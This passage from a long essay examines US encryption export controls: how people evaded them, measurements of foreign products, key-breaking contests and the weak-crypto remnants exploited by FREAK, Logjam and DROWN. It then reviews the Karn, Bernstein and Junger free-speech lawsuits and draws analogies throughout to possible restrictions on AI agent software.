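| Writing code abroad | Skilled programmers | Yes, without American help | Developers, website operators |
| Approved foreign subsidiary | Money, foreign staff and months of negotiation | Yes | Corporate customers |
| Copying an American download | One willing person | No | People who knew where to look |
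| Add-ons for weak browsers | A skilled programmer abroad | Apparently, if no American helped | People who knew their browser was weak |
| Email signatures and T-shirts | Almost nothing | Not by email; unclear for shirts | Campaigners |

Anyone with some technical knowledge and an internet connection could therefore get strong encryption, but most people never looked for it. As Diffie and Landau point out, nobody buys a computer system just to be secure. Customers choose software for what it does and take whatever protection comes with it. American companies supplied much of the world's software, and an ordinary Netscape user abroad had 40-bit encryption unless they made the effort to replace it.

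For these users, the main improvements came from the government. In June 1997 the Commerce Department let Netscape export a browser with 128-bit encryption, according to a company announcement copied in *Netscape, 128-bit export* (Glenn, 1997). The stronger protection worked only with certified applications. The general limit for mass-market browsers later rose to 56 bits, and Hecker found it still in place at the end of 1999.

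Diffie and Landau conclude that the controls reduced the use of strong encryption both abroad and at home, and that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, which wanted looser rules, and both thought the 2000 rules were still too strict, so they had little reason to exaggerate the policy's success. Some of the evaders were more pessimistic. Ian Grigg, who wrote Financial Cryptography's account of the scanning, thought the government had won a strategic victory. Gilmore, quoted in Choate (2001), *FreeSWAN & US export controls*, believed the campaigners had overturned the controls, but only "by a pretty thin margin".

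The controls could help an intelligence agency even though experts evaded them. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages are worth recording. An encrypted message stands out when almost nobody encrypts, but if everyone does, even weakly, the agency has too much to store and search. While PGP had few users, their messages attracted attention even though they could hide the contents.

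Limiting agent software would achieve less by holding back ordinary users. If officials fear that a skilled group will use an agent to attack computer networks, restricting millions of other people to a basic scaffold doesn't help much. The encryption rules did least to stop people with the skill and motivation to get around them, and a policy meant to prevent such attacks would most need to stop people like that.

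## Measurements: what the controls achieved and what they cost

Researchers have measured how many foreign encryption products existed, how quickly outsiders could break the keys that officials allowed abroad, how much business American companies lost because of the controls, and how many web servers still accepted weak encryption long after the rules had changed. The key-breaking results are reliable because anyone could check a recovered key, but the evidence on lost business is much weaker. None of this work measured how much foreign traffic the intelligence agencies could still read, although preserving that ability was a main purpose of the controls.

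### Foreign products

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Lance Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) identified 805 hardware and software encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. Such counts mattered in Congress. At a Senate hearing on the PROTECT Act, a senator who backed the bill said it would allow exports of strong encryption as soon as foreign products offered the same strength.

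The group started from a survey that had been running since 1993 and listed 656 foreign products in December 1997. They updated it by searching the web, reading trade magazines and buyers' guides, and asking for information in newsgroups and on mailing lists, including the cypherpunks' list. This added 149 products, for a total of 805, but some of that growth may only reflect better searching. Mexico's total, for example, rose from one to six because the group discovered five products from a single company. They updated only some of the older entries, so the 805 may include products that were no longer sold.

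At least 167 of the products, about a fifth, used Triple DES or another method with keys longer than DES's 56 bits. Many of the rest used DES itself. The group judged foreign products to be as good as American ones on average, but based this on a general impression of the products it had bought or downloaded over the years. In a 1996 study, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, the Commerce Department and the NSA warned that customers had no way to determine how strong a product's encryption was.

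Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the survey when governments were considering laws that would force companies to build back doors into encryption. They found 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. About 600 came from suggestions by readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, and the rest from Wikipedia, app stores and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers judged quality from marketing material and described their totals as lower bounds.

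The two totals are not good evidence that foreign encryption declined after the United States relaxed its rules, because the two groups searched in different ways and very few products from 1999 appear in the later list. Schneier and colleagues suggest that the world needed fewer products because people could now download one from anywhere.

Neither survey measured how widely the products were used. In the 2016 list, OpenSSL, which a great many web servers rely on, and dsCrypt, a free Windows program for encrypting files, each count as one Australian entry. Even OpenSSL's country is doubtful, since its volunteers live in several. A count of agent frameworks on GitHub would likewise show that the code is available, but not how many people run it or what they can do with it.

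### How quickly people broke the permitted keys

In July 1995 Hal Finney, a cypherpunk, posted a recording of a Netscape session with 40-bit encryption and challenged others to decrypt it. Two searches for the key succeeded. Damien Doligez's took eight days, and a team that included Eric Young, the author of SSLeay, finished about two hours before him. Richard Clayton, who listed such efforts on a Cambridge University website, recorded that one search covered just over half the possible keys and the other more than 99.6 per cent, because it had started in the wrong half. A search covers half the keys on average, so the time any single search takes depends partly on luck.

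Netscape replied that breaking one session would take at least $10,000 of computing time. ICE, a computer maker, later put the cost at $584 on its own hardware. Both companies had a commercial interest in their estimates, so the contests that RSA Data Security began in 1997 are better evidence.

| Date | Key | Time | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | 8 days | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers |
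| January 1997 | 40-bit RC5 | 3.5 hours | About 250 idle university computers |
| February 1997 | 48-bit RC5 | 13 days | 3,500 computers |
| 1997 | 56-bit DES | 96 days | Many computers, coordinated over the internet |
| February 1998 | 56-bit DES | 39 or 41 days | Tens of thousands of computers |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | 56 hours | One purpose-built machine, under $250,000 |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | 22 hours 15 minutes | The same machine and nearly 100,000 PCs |

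Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley student, won the 40-bit contest on the day it opened. Goldberg (1997), in *Last nail for US crypto export policy?*, called exportable cryptography "totally insecure". His computers tried 100 billion keys an hour, a speed at which the average search would take five and a half hours. Stewart (1997) pointed out on the same mailing list that Goldberg had found the right key "a shade early". The next result came two weeks later, and Farber (1997) forwarded RSA's announcement of it.

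The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built the 1998 machine in a project led by its co-founder John Gilmore, who had also started FreeS/WAN. According to EFF, government officials had claimed that governments could not decrypt DES, or that decrypting one message would take a multimillion-dollar network of computers months. EFF built the machine in less than a year to test these claims. According to Rambus, a chip company, more than 37,000 search units on custom chips tried keys and rejected nearly all the wrong ones, and an ordinary PC then applied a stricter test to the remaining keys. Most of the budget went on research and design, so a second machine would have been much cheaper.

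EFF reported that its machine tested 88 billion keys a second. At that rate, trying all 2⁵⁶ DES keys takes about nine and a half days and an average search takes 4.7 days, so the 56-hour result was lucky. Blaze and colleagues had estimated that a search would take 546 days with $10,000 of programmable chips at 1995 prices. EFF spent up to 25 times as much and got a machine about 115 times as fast. EFF (1999) reported that in the last contest the machine and the volunteers' PCs together tested 245 billion keys a second.

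Whitfield Diffie, who helped invent public-key cryptography, said in EFF's announcement that the machine mattered more than the earlier volunteer efforts because a criminal gang or a foreign company could hide one like it in a back room. Nobody could use the volunteers' method to read stolen messages, because a search that involves thousands of people on the internet can't be hidden. EFF published the complete design, but only in a printed book, because posting it online might have been an illegal export.

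The difference between 40 and 56 bits probably mattered more to an intelligence agency than whether someone could break a single message. A machine that tried 88 billion keys a second would find a 40-bit key in about six seconds on average, or some 14,000 a day, but would need almost five days for each 56-bit DES key. The contests therefore support the view that 40-bit products were useful to an agency with many messages to read, but they also show that these products gave users little protection from anyone else.

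### What the rules cost American companies

Much of the evidence on lost business came from people who wanted the controls loosened. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey. Two of its five authors worked for Network Associates, which sold security software. One of the survey's stated goals was to look for evidence that the rules threatened American leadership in information technology. This is a reason to examine the claims about harm carefully, though it doesn't make the product count wrong.

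The survey reprints a 1998 report from a subcommittee of the President's Export Council, whose members included people from industry, universities and law enforcement. The subcommittee called the damage to American industry "palpable". Business customers treated encryption as an item on a checklist, and a product without it lost the sale. But the subcommittee also thought the difference between American and foreign rules was only one of several factors that determined who succeeded.

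The main example was Brokat, a German company founded in 1994. It offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Four years later it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, because customers who came for the encryption bought other software too.

Brokat's case shows why it is so hard to estimate the losses in dollars. An estimate that counted only encryption sales would miss at least 90 per cent of Brokat's business. Counting all of it assumes that an American company would have won every contract under different rules. Some would surely have gone to Brokat anyway, or to another German firm that knew the local banks. Any total for the whole industry depends on how many such contracts the estimator assumes were lost, and nobody could observe the actual number.

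Check Point, an Israeli company the survey lists among nine foreign competitors, is a less convincing example. In 1997 it led the world market for firewalls, which control traffic in and out of a network, with a 23 per cent share worth $83 million. But in early 1999 it earned 45 per cent of its revenue in the United States. American rivals could sell encryption of any strength there, so export controls can't explain why those customers chose Check Point.

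The 1996 study by Commerce and the NSA had the opposite bias, since both agencies helped run the controls. They found that American companies still dominated the world software market, and that American encryption remained the leading choice in markets where nobody offered a strong alternative. But they conceded that customers sometimes picked a foreign product because it was labeled as more secure, even though it might be less secure than advertised, and that the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of ordinary software.

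The rules also damaged the reputation of American products. Hoffman and colleagues found foreign companies saying on their websites that American products meant red tape and weak encryption. According to the President's subcommittee, foreign governments and local security firms often told customers in their countries that every American product had a back door. This was false, but Lotus's arrangement with the NSA over Notes probably made it easier to believe.

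These studies looked at sellers. People who used 40-bit software were also harmed if someone read their bank details or business plans, but secret copying leaves no record comparable to sales figures. The best measurements of harm to users date from 15 years after the rules changed.

### Weak encryption that outlived the rules

Websites whose addresses begin with HTTPS encrypt their connections with TLS, the successor to SSL. At the start of each connection, the browser lists the encryption methods it supports and the server picks one. To comply with the export rules, the designers of SSL and the first version of TLS included deliberately weak methods alongside the strong ones. Browsers stopped offering the weak methods after the United States relaxed its rules in 2000, but many servers went on accepting them, which seemed safe as long as no browser offered them.

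In 2015 two groups of researchers found that an attacker could ask on the browser's behalf. Both attacks, FREAK and Logjam, require someone who can intercept and change traffic between the two sides, such as the operator of a wireless network. They work by a downgrade:

1. The browser asks for strong encryption.
2. The attacker changes the request so that the server sees a request for export-grade encryption.
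3. The server sends back a weak key with a valid signature, and the attacker makes the reply look like an answer to the original request.
4. If the browser accepts the key, the attacker breaks it and can then read or alter everything that follows.

FREAK depended on bugs that made browsers, including Safari, Internet Explorer and Chrome on Android, accept a weak RSA key they had not requested. The key was 512 bits long, the limit the NSA had accepted for mass-market software in 1992. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet daily to see which servers would supply such a key.

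Logjam exploited a flaw in TLS itself, which Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues discovered and described in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. The flaw affected a different way of agreeing on keys, called Diffie-Hellman, in which the two sides exchange numbers calculated from a large prime and each derives the same secret from them. A server using a 512-bit export-grade prime signed the prime but not the name of the method it had chosen, so the browser could not tell the weak method from an ordinary one. An attacker needed about a week of heavy computing to prepare for each prime, but could then break individual connections in about a minute. Two primes accounted for 92 per cent of the vulnerable popular sites.

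*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) described an attack that did not need to weaken the victim's connection. It used SSLv2, which its designers had replaced by 1996. An attacker recorded about 1,000 modern connections and sent altered copies of their encrypted keys to a server that still accepted SSLv2 and had the same RSA key. In SSLv2's export-grade mode, only 40 bits of the session key were secret, so the attacker could search them and learn part of what the server had decrypted. After about 40,000 connections to the SSLv2 server, the attacker could read one of the 1,000 recordings. That server could be the website itself or a mail server that the same organisation had set up with the same key.

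| Attack | What it exploited | Work for the attacker | HTTPS servers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK (2015) | 512-bit RSA keys | About three hours on 1,800 rented processor cores for each key | 26.3% of all servers; 36.7% of those with certificates that browsers trust |
| Logjam (2015) | 512-bit Diffie-Hellman primes | A week for each prime, then about 70 seconds a connection | 8.4% of HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains; 3.4% or 4.9% of servers with trusted certificates |
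| DROWN (2016) | SSLv2 and 40-bit keys | Under eight hours and $440 | 33% of all servers; 22% of those with trusted certificates |

Adrian and colleagues give both figures for Logjam's share of trusted servers, but their server counts for each prime fit the higher one. For DROWN, only 17 per cent of HTTPS servers accepted SSLv2 themselves, but shared keys roughly doubled the number at risk. All of these figures are shares of servers that were vulnerable to attack, and they don't measure how many people anyone actually spied on.

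The cleanup was uneven. A week after researchers announced FREAK, the vulnerable share of servers with trusted certificates had fallen from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent, but among the million most popular domains it had fallen only from 9.6 to 8.5 per cent. The sites that Durumeric and colleagues still listed as vulnerable included those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and their own university, Michigan. Browser makers could protect their users from FREAK with an update, but Aviram and colleagues explained on their website that browser makers could do nothing practical about DROWN. Users had to wait for each server's operator to act.

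David Adrian, who worked on both Logjam and DROWN, argued in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (2016) that the export rules had weakened protocol design so much that they harmed people who used modern encryption. He told Threatpost (2016) that his team hadn't expected anyone to still support export-grade encryption.

The export rules are partly to blame, since nobody would have put 512-bit keys into the standard without them. But programmers kept adding those keys after 2000, when no American rule required them. The most common of the weak Logjam primes first appeared in Apache, a popular web server, in 2005. Until April 2015, the FBI's own website used a 512-bit prime even for ordinary connections. SSLv2 also had serious flaws unrelated to exports.

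A rule for agent software could leave similar remnants if it made developers support a restricted version alongside the full one. A version restricted only to taking fewer steps would do little damage. A version with weaker permission checks for foreign users would be more dangerous if an attacker could make an agent switch to it years after the rule ended.

### Did the controls fail, or did they buy time?

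The 1999 survey showed that a foreign buyer who wanted strong encryption could by then choose from at least 167 products, so the controls could not keep it from anyone determined to have it. People who think the controls failed usually point to such product counts. Schneier and colleagues wrote that the survey showed that the restrictions "did nothing to reduce their availability around the world". The survey can't support that stronger claim, because nobody knows how many foreign products there would have been without the controls. There might have been fewer, since some foreign companies grew by selling what Americans could not, or more, since foreign programmers could have built on American code.

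Others, including Diffie and Landau, argue that the controls worked for years because most people never made that choice. This fits what intelligence officials told the National Research Council committee in 1996, that the policy's purpose was delay. Kenneth Dam, a former Deputy Secretary of State, chaired the committee, which included people from the intelligence world. Its members thought that wide use of encryption was inevitable and would do more good than harm, but they still recommended relaxing the controls progressively and keeping some of them. They also recommended allowing exports of DES, which they considered secure enough at the time. EFF's machine broke DES two years later, but an agency that needed days for each DES message would still have lost most of its ability to read traffic in bulk.

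There is good evidence that buyers did not seek out encryption. According to *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, users wanted it built into the software they already had, and would not pay more for it than the threat seemed to justify. Manufacturers wanted to make one product as cheaply as possible and sell it as widely as possible. Even the 2016 survey, which argues that back-door laws would be futile, predicts that such a law would mainly affect people who were not worried enough about surveillance to switch products.

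Opponents sometimes inadvertently argued that the controls were effective. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by a coalition of civil liberties groups, called export controls "the most powerful obstacle" to the development and free flow of encryption. Campaigners had an incentive to exaggerate the harm, but it is hard to argue both that the rules were the main obstacle to encryption and that they had no effect. The two complaints are consistent only if the rules held back ordinary users but not experts.

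The argument that the controls delayed encryption also has a weakness, which is that encryption might have spread slowly without them. Of the million most popular domains that Adrian and colleagues scanned in March 2015, only about 539,000 offered HTTPS, even though the export rules had stopped being an obstacle 15 years earlier. Website owners had presumably decided that encryption was not worth the trouble, and many would have decided the same in 1996. The controls explain why a foreign Netscape user had 40-bit encryption instead of 128-bit, but not why so much traffic was unencrypted.

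To settle how well the controls worked, we would need to know how much foreign traffic people encrypted each year and with what key length, how many copies of the foreign products they used, and whether the NSA's targets relied on ordinary American software. Terrorists and foreign armies may have been among the first to look for something better. Most importantly, we would need to know what the agency learned from messages that stronger encryption would have hidden. That information, if anyone has it, is classified. On the public evidence, I think the controls failed against determined users and partly succeeded in keeping everyone else's encryption weak, though nobody can measure for how long.

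A government that restricted agent software could collect better evidence if it started before the rule took effect. Companies that run models on their own servers can count requests from each country, so they could see whether foreign use fell, moved to other suppliers or stayed the same. They could not count people who run models on their own machines, and those users would be the hardest to reach with a restriction on scaffolds.

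## The encryption lawsuits and what they decided

In the mid-1990s Philip Karn, Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger each sued the US government for the right to send encryption source code abroad or put it online. Several judges held that source code is speech, but no appeals court judgment against the export controls survived, because the government changed its rules before any case reached a final ruling. The usual account, in which the courts struck down the controls, overstates what they decided.

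The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech. A judge in a software case has to decide whether the amendment covers the software. The government may still restrict covered software if it has a strong enough reason and follows a fair procedure.

### Karn: the book and the disk

In February 1994 Karn, a network engineer, asked the State Department whether its rules covered Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, which contains printed source code for several encryption methods. Officials replied within three weeks that the book was not covered. Karn then submitted a disk containing the same code, and they classified the disk as a munition. He appealed twice within the department. One answer took four months and the other six, although Karn (1999) says in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that officials were supposed to reply in 30 days.

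Karn sued in September 1995, arguing that treating the disk and the book differently was arbitrary and that controlling the disk violated his freedom of speech. Judge Charles Richey rejected both arguments in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996).

Federal courts can normally overturn an agency's arbitrary decision, but the Arms Export Control Act barred them from reviewing the designation of an item as a munition. Karn's lawyers argued that the bar covered only the published munitions list, so a judge could still decide whether a particular disk was on it. Judge Richey called this reading strained and feared that every disappointed exporter would go to court. His own reading left exporters with no legal remedy if they thought officials had misread the list.

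The bar did not extend to constitutional claims. Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment covered the code, though he wrote in a footnote that source codes were "merely a means of commanding a computer to perform a function". He then applied a test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card. Under this test, which lawyers call intermediate scrutiny, a government that restricts speech only as a side effect of pursuing something else has to show that its interest is important and that it burdens speech no more than that interest requires. Richey thought the test applied because officials controlled the disk for what it could do, not for any idea it expressed.

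Karn's best argument was that the code was already available abroad, so blocking the export of his disk protected nothing. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy and refused to examine it. He added that foreign intelligence targets would have more cryptographic products to choose from if Karn could export his. That is true of any product, however many others foreigners already have. Surveys of foreign products, like the one by Hoffman and colleagues, would have been useless to a plaintiff before a judge who took this view.

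Karn appealed. On 30 December 1996, 11 days before the hearing, the Commerce Department took over the controls and issued its own rules. Both sides asked the appeals court to decide the constitutional question anyway. The D.C. Circuit instead sent the case back to the district court to consider the new rules, in *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), a short unpublished judgment that lawyers may not cite as precedent.

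The Commerce Department turned Karn down too, and he returned to court. In February 1999 Judge Louis Oberdorfer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, who had taken over after Richey's death, ordered a hearing in *Karn v. United States Department of State*. He asked for evidence on a single factual question, whether the disk and the book differed materially for someone who wanted a working encryption program. Richey had thought the extra time needed to use printed code justified the distinction. By 1999 the PGP volunteers had cut this work to about a minute a page, so the government might have struggled to defend the distinction.

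The case ended without settling the legal question. In January 2000 the Commerce Department freed most publicly available source code from export controls, and Karn let the court dismiss his case as moot, meaning there was no longer a dispute to decide. He later wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that this was less satisfying than winning, but that "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

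### Bernstein: three wins and no publication

Bernstein wrote his program, Snuffle, partly to protest the State Department's rules, which controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn an input into a short output that is impractical to reverse. Bernstein showed that a programmer could build an encryption system around any good hash function, which made the distinction look absurd. The source code he submitted left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until somebody added one and compiled the code.

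Bernstein first asked officials about Snuffle in June 1992, while he was a graduate student at Berkeley. They classed the code as a munition but added that a commercial product containing it might not be. The following year they also classed his academic paper and two sets of instructions in English as munitions.

Bernstein sued in February 1995, and the department soon backed away from controlling the paper. It maintained that he could publish or teach the English instructions, but needed a licence if he intended them to help a foreigner operate encryption software.

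Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996, three weeks after Richey's decision in Karn's case, she refused to dismiss the lawsuit and held that source code was speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she held that the State Department's licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a rule that requires people to get official permission before they speak or publish.

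Government lawyers had argued that the controls were not aimed at the content of speech, and had said little about prior restraint. Patel thought they had misunderstood the law, because officials who can refuse or delay a licence at will can use that power against speech they dislike, even if the rule was written for another purpose. But she rejected most of Bernstein's complaints about vague wording and his claim that the rules covered too much speech. She also declined to decide whether people have a constitutional right to communicate in secret. Snuffle had protection "because it is itself speech", she wrote, and not because it enabled encryption, so her reasoning could apply to source code that has nothing to do with privacy.

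The President had already ordered the move to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein had to challenge a new set of rules. In the meantime, the government agreed not to punish him for teaching a cryptography course in spring 1997. According to EFF, he could give his students software and run a website for them, as long as only computers on the university's network could access it. The two sides later amended the agreement to allow access from a dormitory.

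In August 1997, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Patel struck down the Commerce rules too, again as a prior restraint without adequate procedural safeguards. Bernstein had also argued that the emergency-powers law behind the rules did not authorise them, since it excludes "information or informational materials". Patel considered this argument first because judges are supposed to avoid constitutional rulings when they can. It evidently did not settle the case, since she went on to decide the constitutional question.

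Patel's order prohibited officials from "threatening, detaining, prosecuting, discouraging, or otherwise interfering with" anyone who used, discussed or published Bernstein's programs, but it did not cover other people's programs. The journalist Declan McCullagh (1997), in *Commerce Department encryption rules declared unconstitutional*, regretted this but hoped that a narrow order would be harder to overturn. Two weeks later Patel suspended most of the order until the appeal was over, leaving Bernstein free to post only Snuffle and its updates. The Ninth Circuit then suspended the rest without giving a reason, so Bernstein still could not put Snuffle online despite having won three times.

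### The Ninth Circuit panel's reasoning

On 6 May 1999 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld Patel's decision two to one. Bernstein had brought a facial challenge, meaning that he attacked the licensing system as a whole. Under Supreme Court precedent, people can bring such a challenge without applying for a licence if officials have broad power to suppress speech they dislike and the rule is closely connected to expression. Judge Betty Fletcher's majority opinion therefore had to establish both conditions.

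The officials' power was easy to show because the rules gave them no test more specific than national security and foreign policy interests. Government lawyers promised officials would not discriminate between ideas, but Fletcher gave the promise no weight because people censor themselves when they know an official has unlimited power, even if the official never abuses it.

It was harder to decide whether source code was expression. Fletcher compared cryptographers' use of code to mathematicians' use of equations and economists' use of graphs. Government lawyers did not seriously dispute that cryptographers used code this way, but they argued that code differed from a recipe or an instruction manual because it could control a computer directly, without conveying any information to the user.

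Fletcher rejected this for two reasons. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, and the code controls nothing until somebody compiles it. More importantly, she did not think expression loses its protection because it also has a function. She wrote that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not give the government unlimited power to license speech. An agent's prompts and skill files are close to her example, since they are ordinary language that makes a computer act.

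The government also described the rules as a general law that happened to affect speech, like a building code that a newspaper must follow when it builds a printing plant. Fletcher disagreed, because a building permit gives officials only an occasional chance to interfere with a newspaper, while the encryption rules regularly brought scientists' work before officials for review.

After allowing the challenge, Fletcher considered whether the system was lawful. A prior restraint can be lawful if it has strict safeguards. The Supreme Court had set out three in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship.

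| Safeguard | What the Commerce rules provided |
|---|---|
| A decision within a short, fixed time | 90 days, but no limit once officials referred an application to the President, and appeals only "within a reasonable time" |
| Prompt review by a court | None |
| The censor has to go to court and prove its case | The panel did not decide whether this applied |

The system was an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials had unlimited discretion, with no deadlines and no court review. Fletcher noted that the government could also have argued that publication would directly and immediately endanger the nation. The government did not make that argument, and its own account of the danger would have made doing so difficult. Officials mainly feared the gradual spread of encryption to millions of users, which one professor's web page would not cause immediately.

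Fletcher called the holding narrow. She did not hold that all software is expressive, and she gave no opinion on object code. The English instructions were an easier case than the program because they were closer to ordinary speech. A licensing system with clear criteria, firm deadlines and prompt access to a judge might have passed the same test. A licence rule for agent software could include those three safeguards, but the government would then have to decide quickly and defend its refusals in public.

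Judge Myron Bright joined Fletcher with some hesitation. He agreed that programmers communicate through source code, but thought the First Amendment did not protect its other function, controlling computers. He suggested the Supreme Court might take the case.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He saw source code as a tool for building an encryption machine, and thought most people who obtained it wanted to use the machine rather than discuss the code. Because the rules did not restrict printed code, he inferred that they were aimed at what software does. He accepted that Bernstein himself used code to express ideas, and would have let him bring a narrower case about his own publications. But he did not think exporting encryption code was normally expressive, so he would not have allowed a challenge to the rules as a whole.

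Fletcher replied that the government had produced no evidence about how often people used code expressively. That was a fair criticism, but Nelson was probably right about most users, since few people who downloaded PGP can have read its source code. Fletcher was thinking about the cryptographers who wrote and studied such programs, while Nelson was thinking about everyone who ran them. Popular agent frameworks also have far more people running them than writing or studying their code.

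### Junger: a loss, then half a win

Junger taught a course on computers and the law in Cleveland and wanted to post encryption programs on its website to show students how computers work. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that the rules might prevent him from admitting foreign students. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that its encryption controls covered four of the five programs he had submitted. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but he would need a licence to send it electronically if it contained controlled code, and he never applied for one.

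Judge James Gwin ruled against him in July 1998. Gwin expressly disagreed with Patel, as Venable (1998), the law firm that represented Karn, told the court in Washington. He wrote that people overwhelmingly exported encryption source code "to transfer functions, not to communicate ideas", a passage that Nelson quoted the following year.

The Sixth Circuit reversed this decision in April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley*, Chief Judge Boyce Martin (2000) compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He held that the First Amendment covers source code even though it also runs on a computer, but that judges should consider this function when weighing the government's reasons for a restriction.

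For that weighing, Martin pointed to intermediate scrutiny, the test Richey had used against Karn. But Martin expected much more from the government, which had to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them "in a direct and material way". A judge who applied the test this way would have to hear the evidence about foreign products that Richey had refused to examine. The government would have struggled to explain how requiring a licence for Junger's web page kept encryption from people who could already download SSLeay.

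Martin did not apply the test himself. He wrote that national security could outweigh the interest in free speech, but that the evidence so far did not settle whether it did. The Commerce Department had also changed its rules since the hearing. The court therefore ruled on neither version and sent the case back for Gwin to decide whether Junger could bring a facial challenge to the new one.

In the ACLU's *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*, one of Junger's lawyers said this was the first time a federal appeals court had extended the First Amendment to programming languages. Fletcher's panel had reached much the same conclusion 11 months earlier, but its opinion no longer had legal force by then.

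### How the Bernstein ruling disappeared

The government had asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and a majority of its active judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel. In a two-sentence order in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* on 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999) announced the rehearing and withdrew Fletcher's opinion. EFF said it was disappointed but not surprised, and expected the dispute to reach the Supreme Court.

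The court scheduled the rehearing for March 2000, but it never took place. The Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January, and in April the judges returned the case to Patel. Bernstein thought the new rules still burdened researchers, so he filed an amended complaint.

At a hearing in October 2002, Justice Department lawyer Anthony Coppolino told Patel that officials did not want an email every time researchers at a conference changed an algorithm. He also said that commercial book publishers did not need licences. Patel relied on these assurances and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. She wrote that Bernstein could come back if there was a "concrete threat of enforcement". Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, promised to return to court if officials started harassing security researchers.

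Open Access News' *OA to encryption software now OK, sometimes* (2003) said that Bernstein "never got his vindication". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case database entry, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, lists the government as the winner and records no relief for Bernstein.

| Ruling | Winner | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Karn, district court, March 1996 | Government | The appeals court sent the case back; later moot |
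| Bernstein, district court, December 1996 | Bernstein | A ruling on the replacement rules superseded it |
| Bernstein, district court, August 1997 | Bernstein | The appeals court suspended the order; new rules followed |
| Junger, district court, July 1998 | Government | The Sixth Circuit reversed it |
| Bernstein, Ninth Circuit panel, May 1999 | Bernstein | The Ninth Circuit withdrew it |
| Junger, Sixth Circuit, April 2000 | Junger, on coverage only | Still stands |

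The people involved helped to spread the more triumphant version. EFF says on its page about the case that the Ninth Circuit found the regulations unconstitutional, but doesn't mention that the opinion was withdrawn, which EFF itself had announced in 1999. Karn wrote in June 2000 that two appeals courts now held that the First Amendment protected source code, when only one such opinion remained. Bernstein correctly counted four court decisions in his favour, but the first only let his case continue and the last had been withdrawn.

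Junger was more careful in a comment that appears in LinuxSecurity's *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed*. He pointed out that Bernstein had won in both courts and that he himself had lost at first, yet Junger's case had become the leading decision on programs as speech. Federal trial judges in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee have to follow it. Lawyers elsewhere can cite it only as persuasive authority, as they can Fletcher's reasoning. Later appeals courts, in the Corley case of 2001 and a Third Circuit case of 2026, had to decide for themselves how far First Amendment coverage extends.

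### Changing the rules during a lawsuit

Federal courts decide only live disputes, so a plaintiff has to challenge a rule that is still in force and show a real prospect that officials will enforce it. The government can therefore end a case, or force it to start over, by replacing the rule or promising not to enforce it.

The government did not have to change its policy much. In its 2002 brief, *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the Justice Department acknowledged that the Commerce rules of December 1996 had "maintained largely the same export licensing policy". But the rules were new, so Karn lost his chance of an appeals court ruling and Bernstein had to win again in the district court. The January 2000 rule gave the plaintiffs much more of what they wanted and stopped the Ninth Circuit's rehearing. Coppolino's assurances in 2002 resolved the remaining issues.

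The law professor Michael Froomkin thought this was deliberate. His blog post *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) describes a strategy of easing the rules "whenever they looked about to be struck down". The dates fit his account. President Clinton ordered the move to Commerce about three weeks before Patel's December 1996 ruling, and the 2000 rule came out two months before the rehearing.

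But the government had other reasons to act at those times. Software companies had wanted the move to Commerce for years, and the government was ahead in Karn's case when Clinton ordered it. In January 2000 the government had just got rid of the panel's opinion, which left it in a better legal position than the previous summer. The lawsuits may have affected the timing without being the main reason the government acted.

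The plaintiffs had to spend years on cases that kept starting over. Karn waited six years from his first letter to the end of his case, which he could afford because his lawyers did not charge him. Bernstein waited 11 years. An agent framework can change so much in one year that a developer who sued over a licensing rule might win the right to publish a version that was already obsolete.

### What the lawsuits achieved

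Bernstein got some practical results without a final judgment. The State Department dropped its claim over his academic paper, he was able to teach his course, and Coppolino's statements in court gave other researchers something to cite if officials ever pursued them. The Commerce Department also answered his written questions about what the January 2000 rule meant. For someone deciding whether to post a program, a clear answer from the licensing office could be more useful than a favourable opinion that a higher court had suspended.

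Bernstein's lawyers also gave the court documents in which the Justice Department's constitutional experts had warned that the munitions rules extended "too broadly into an area of protected First Amendment speech". The experts were writing mainly about technical information, not encryption programs. Still, the warning shows that officials knew about the constitutional problem years before Bernstein sued but kept the controls.

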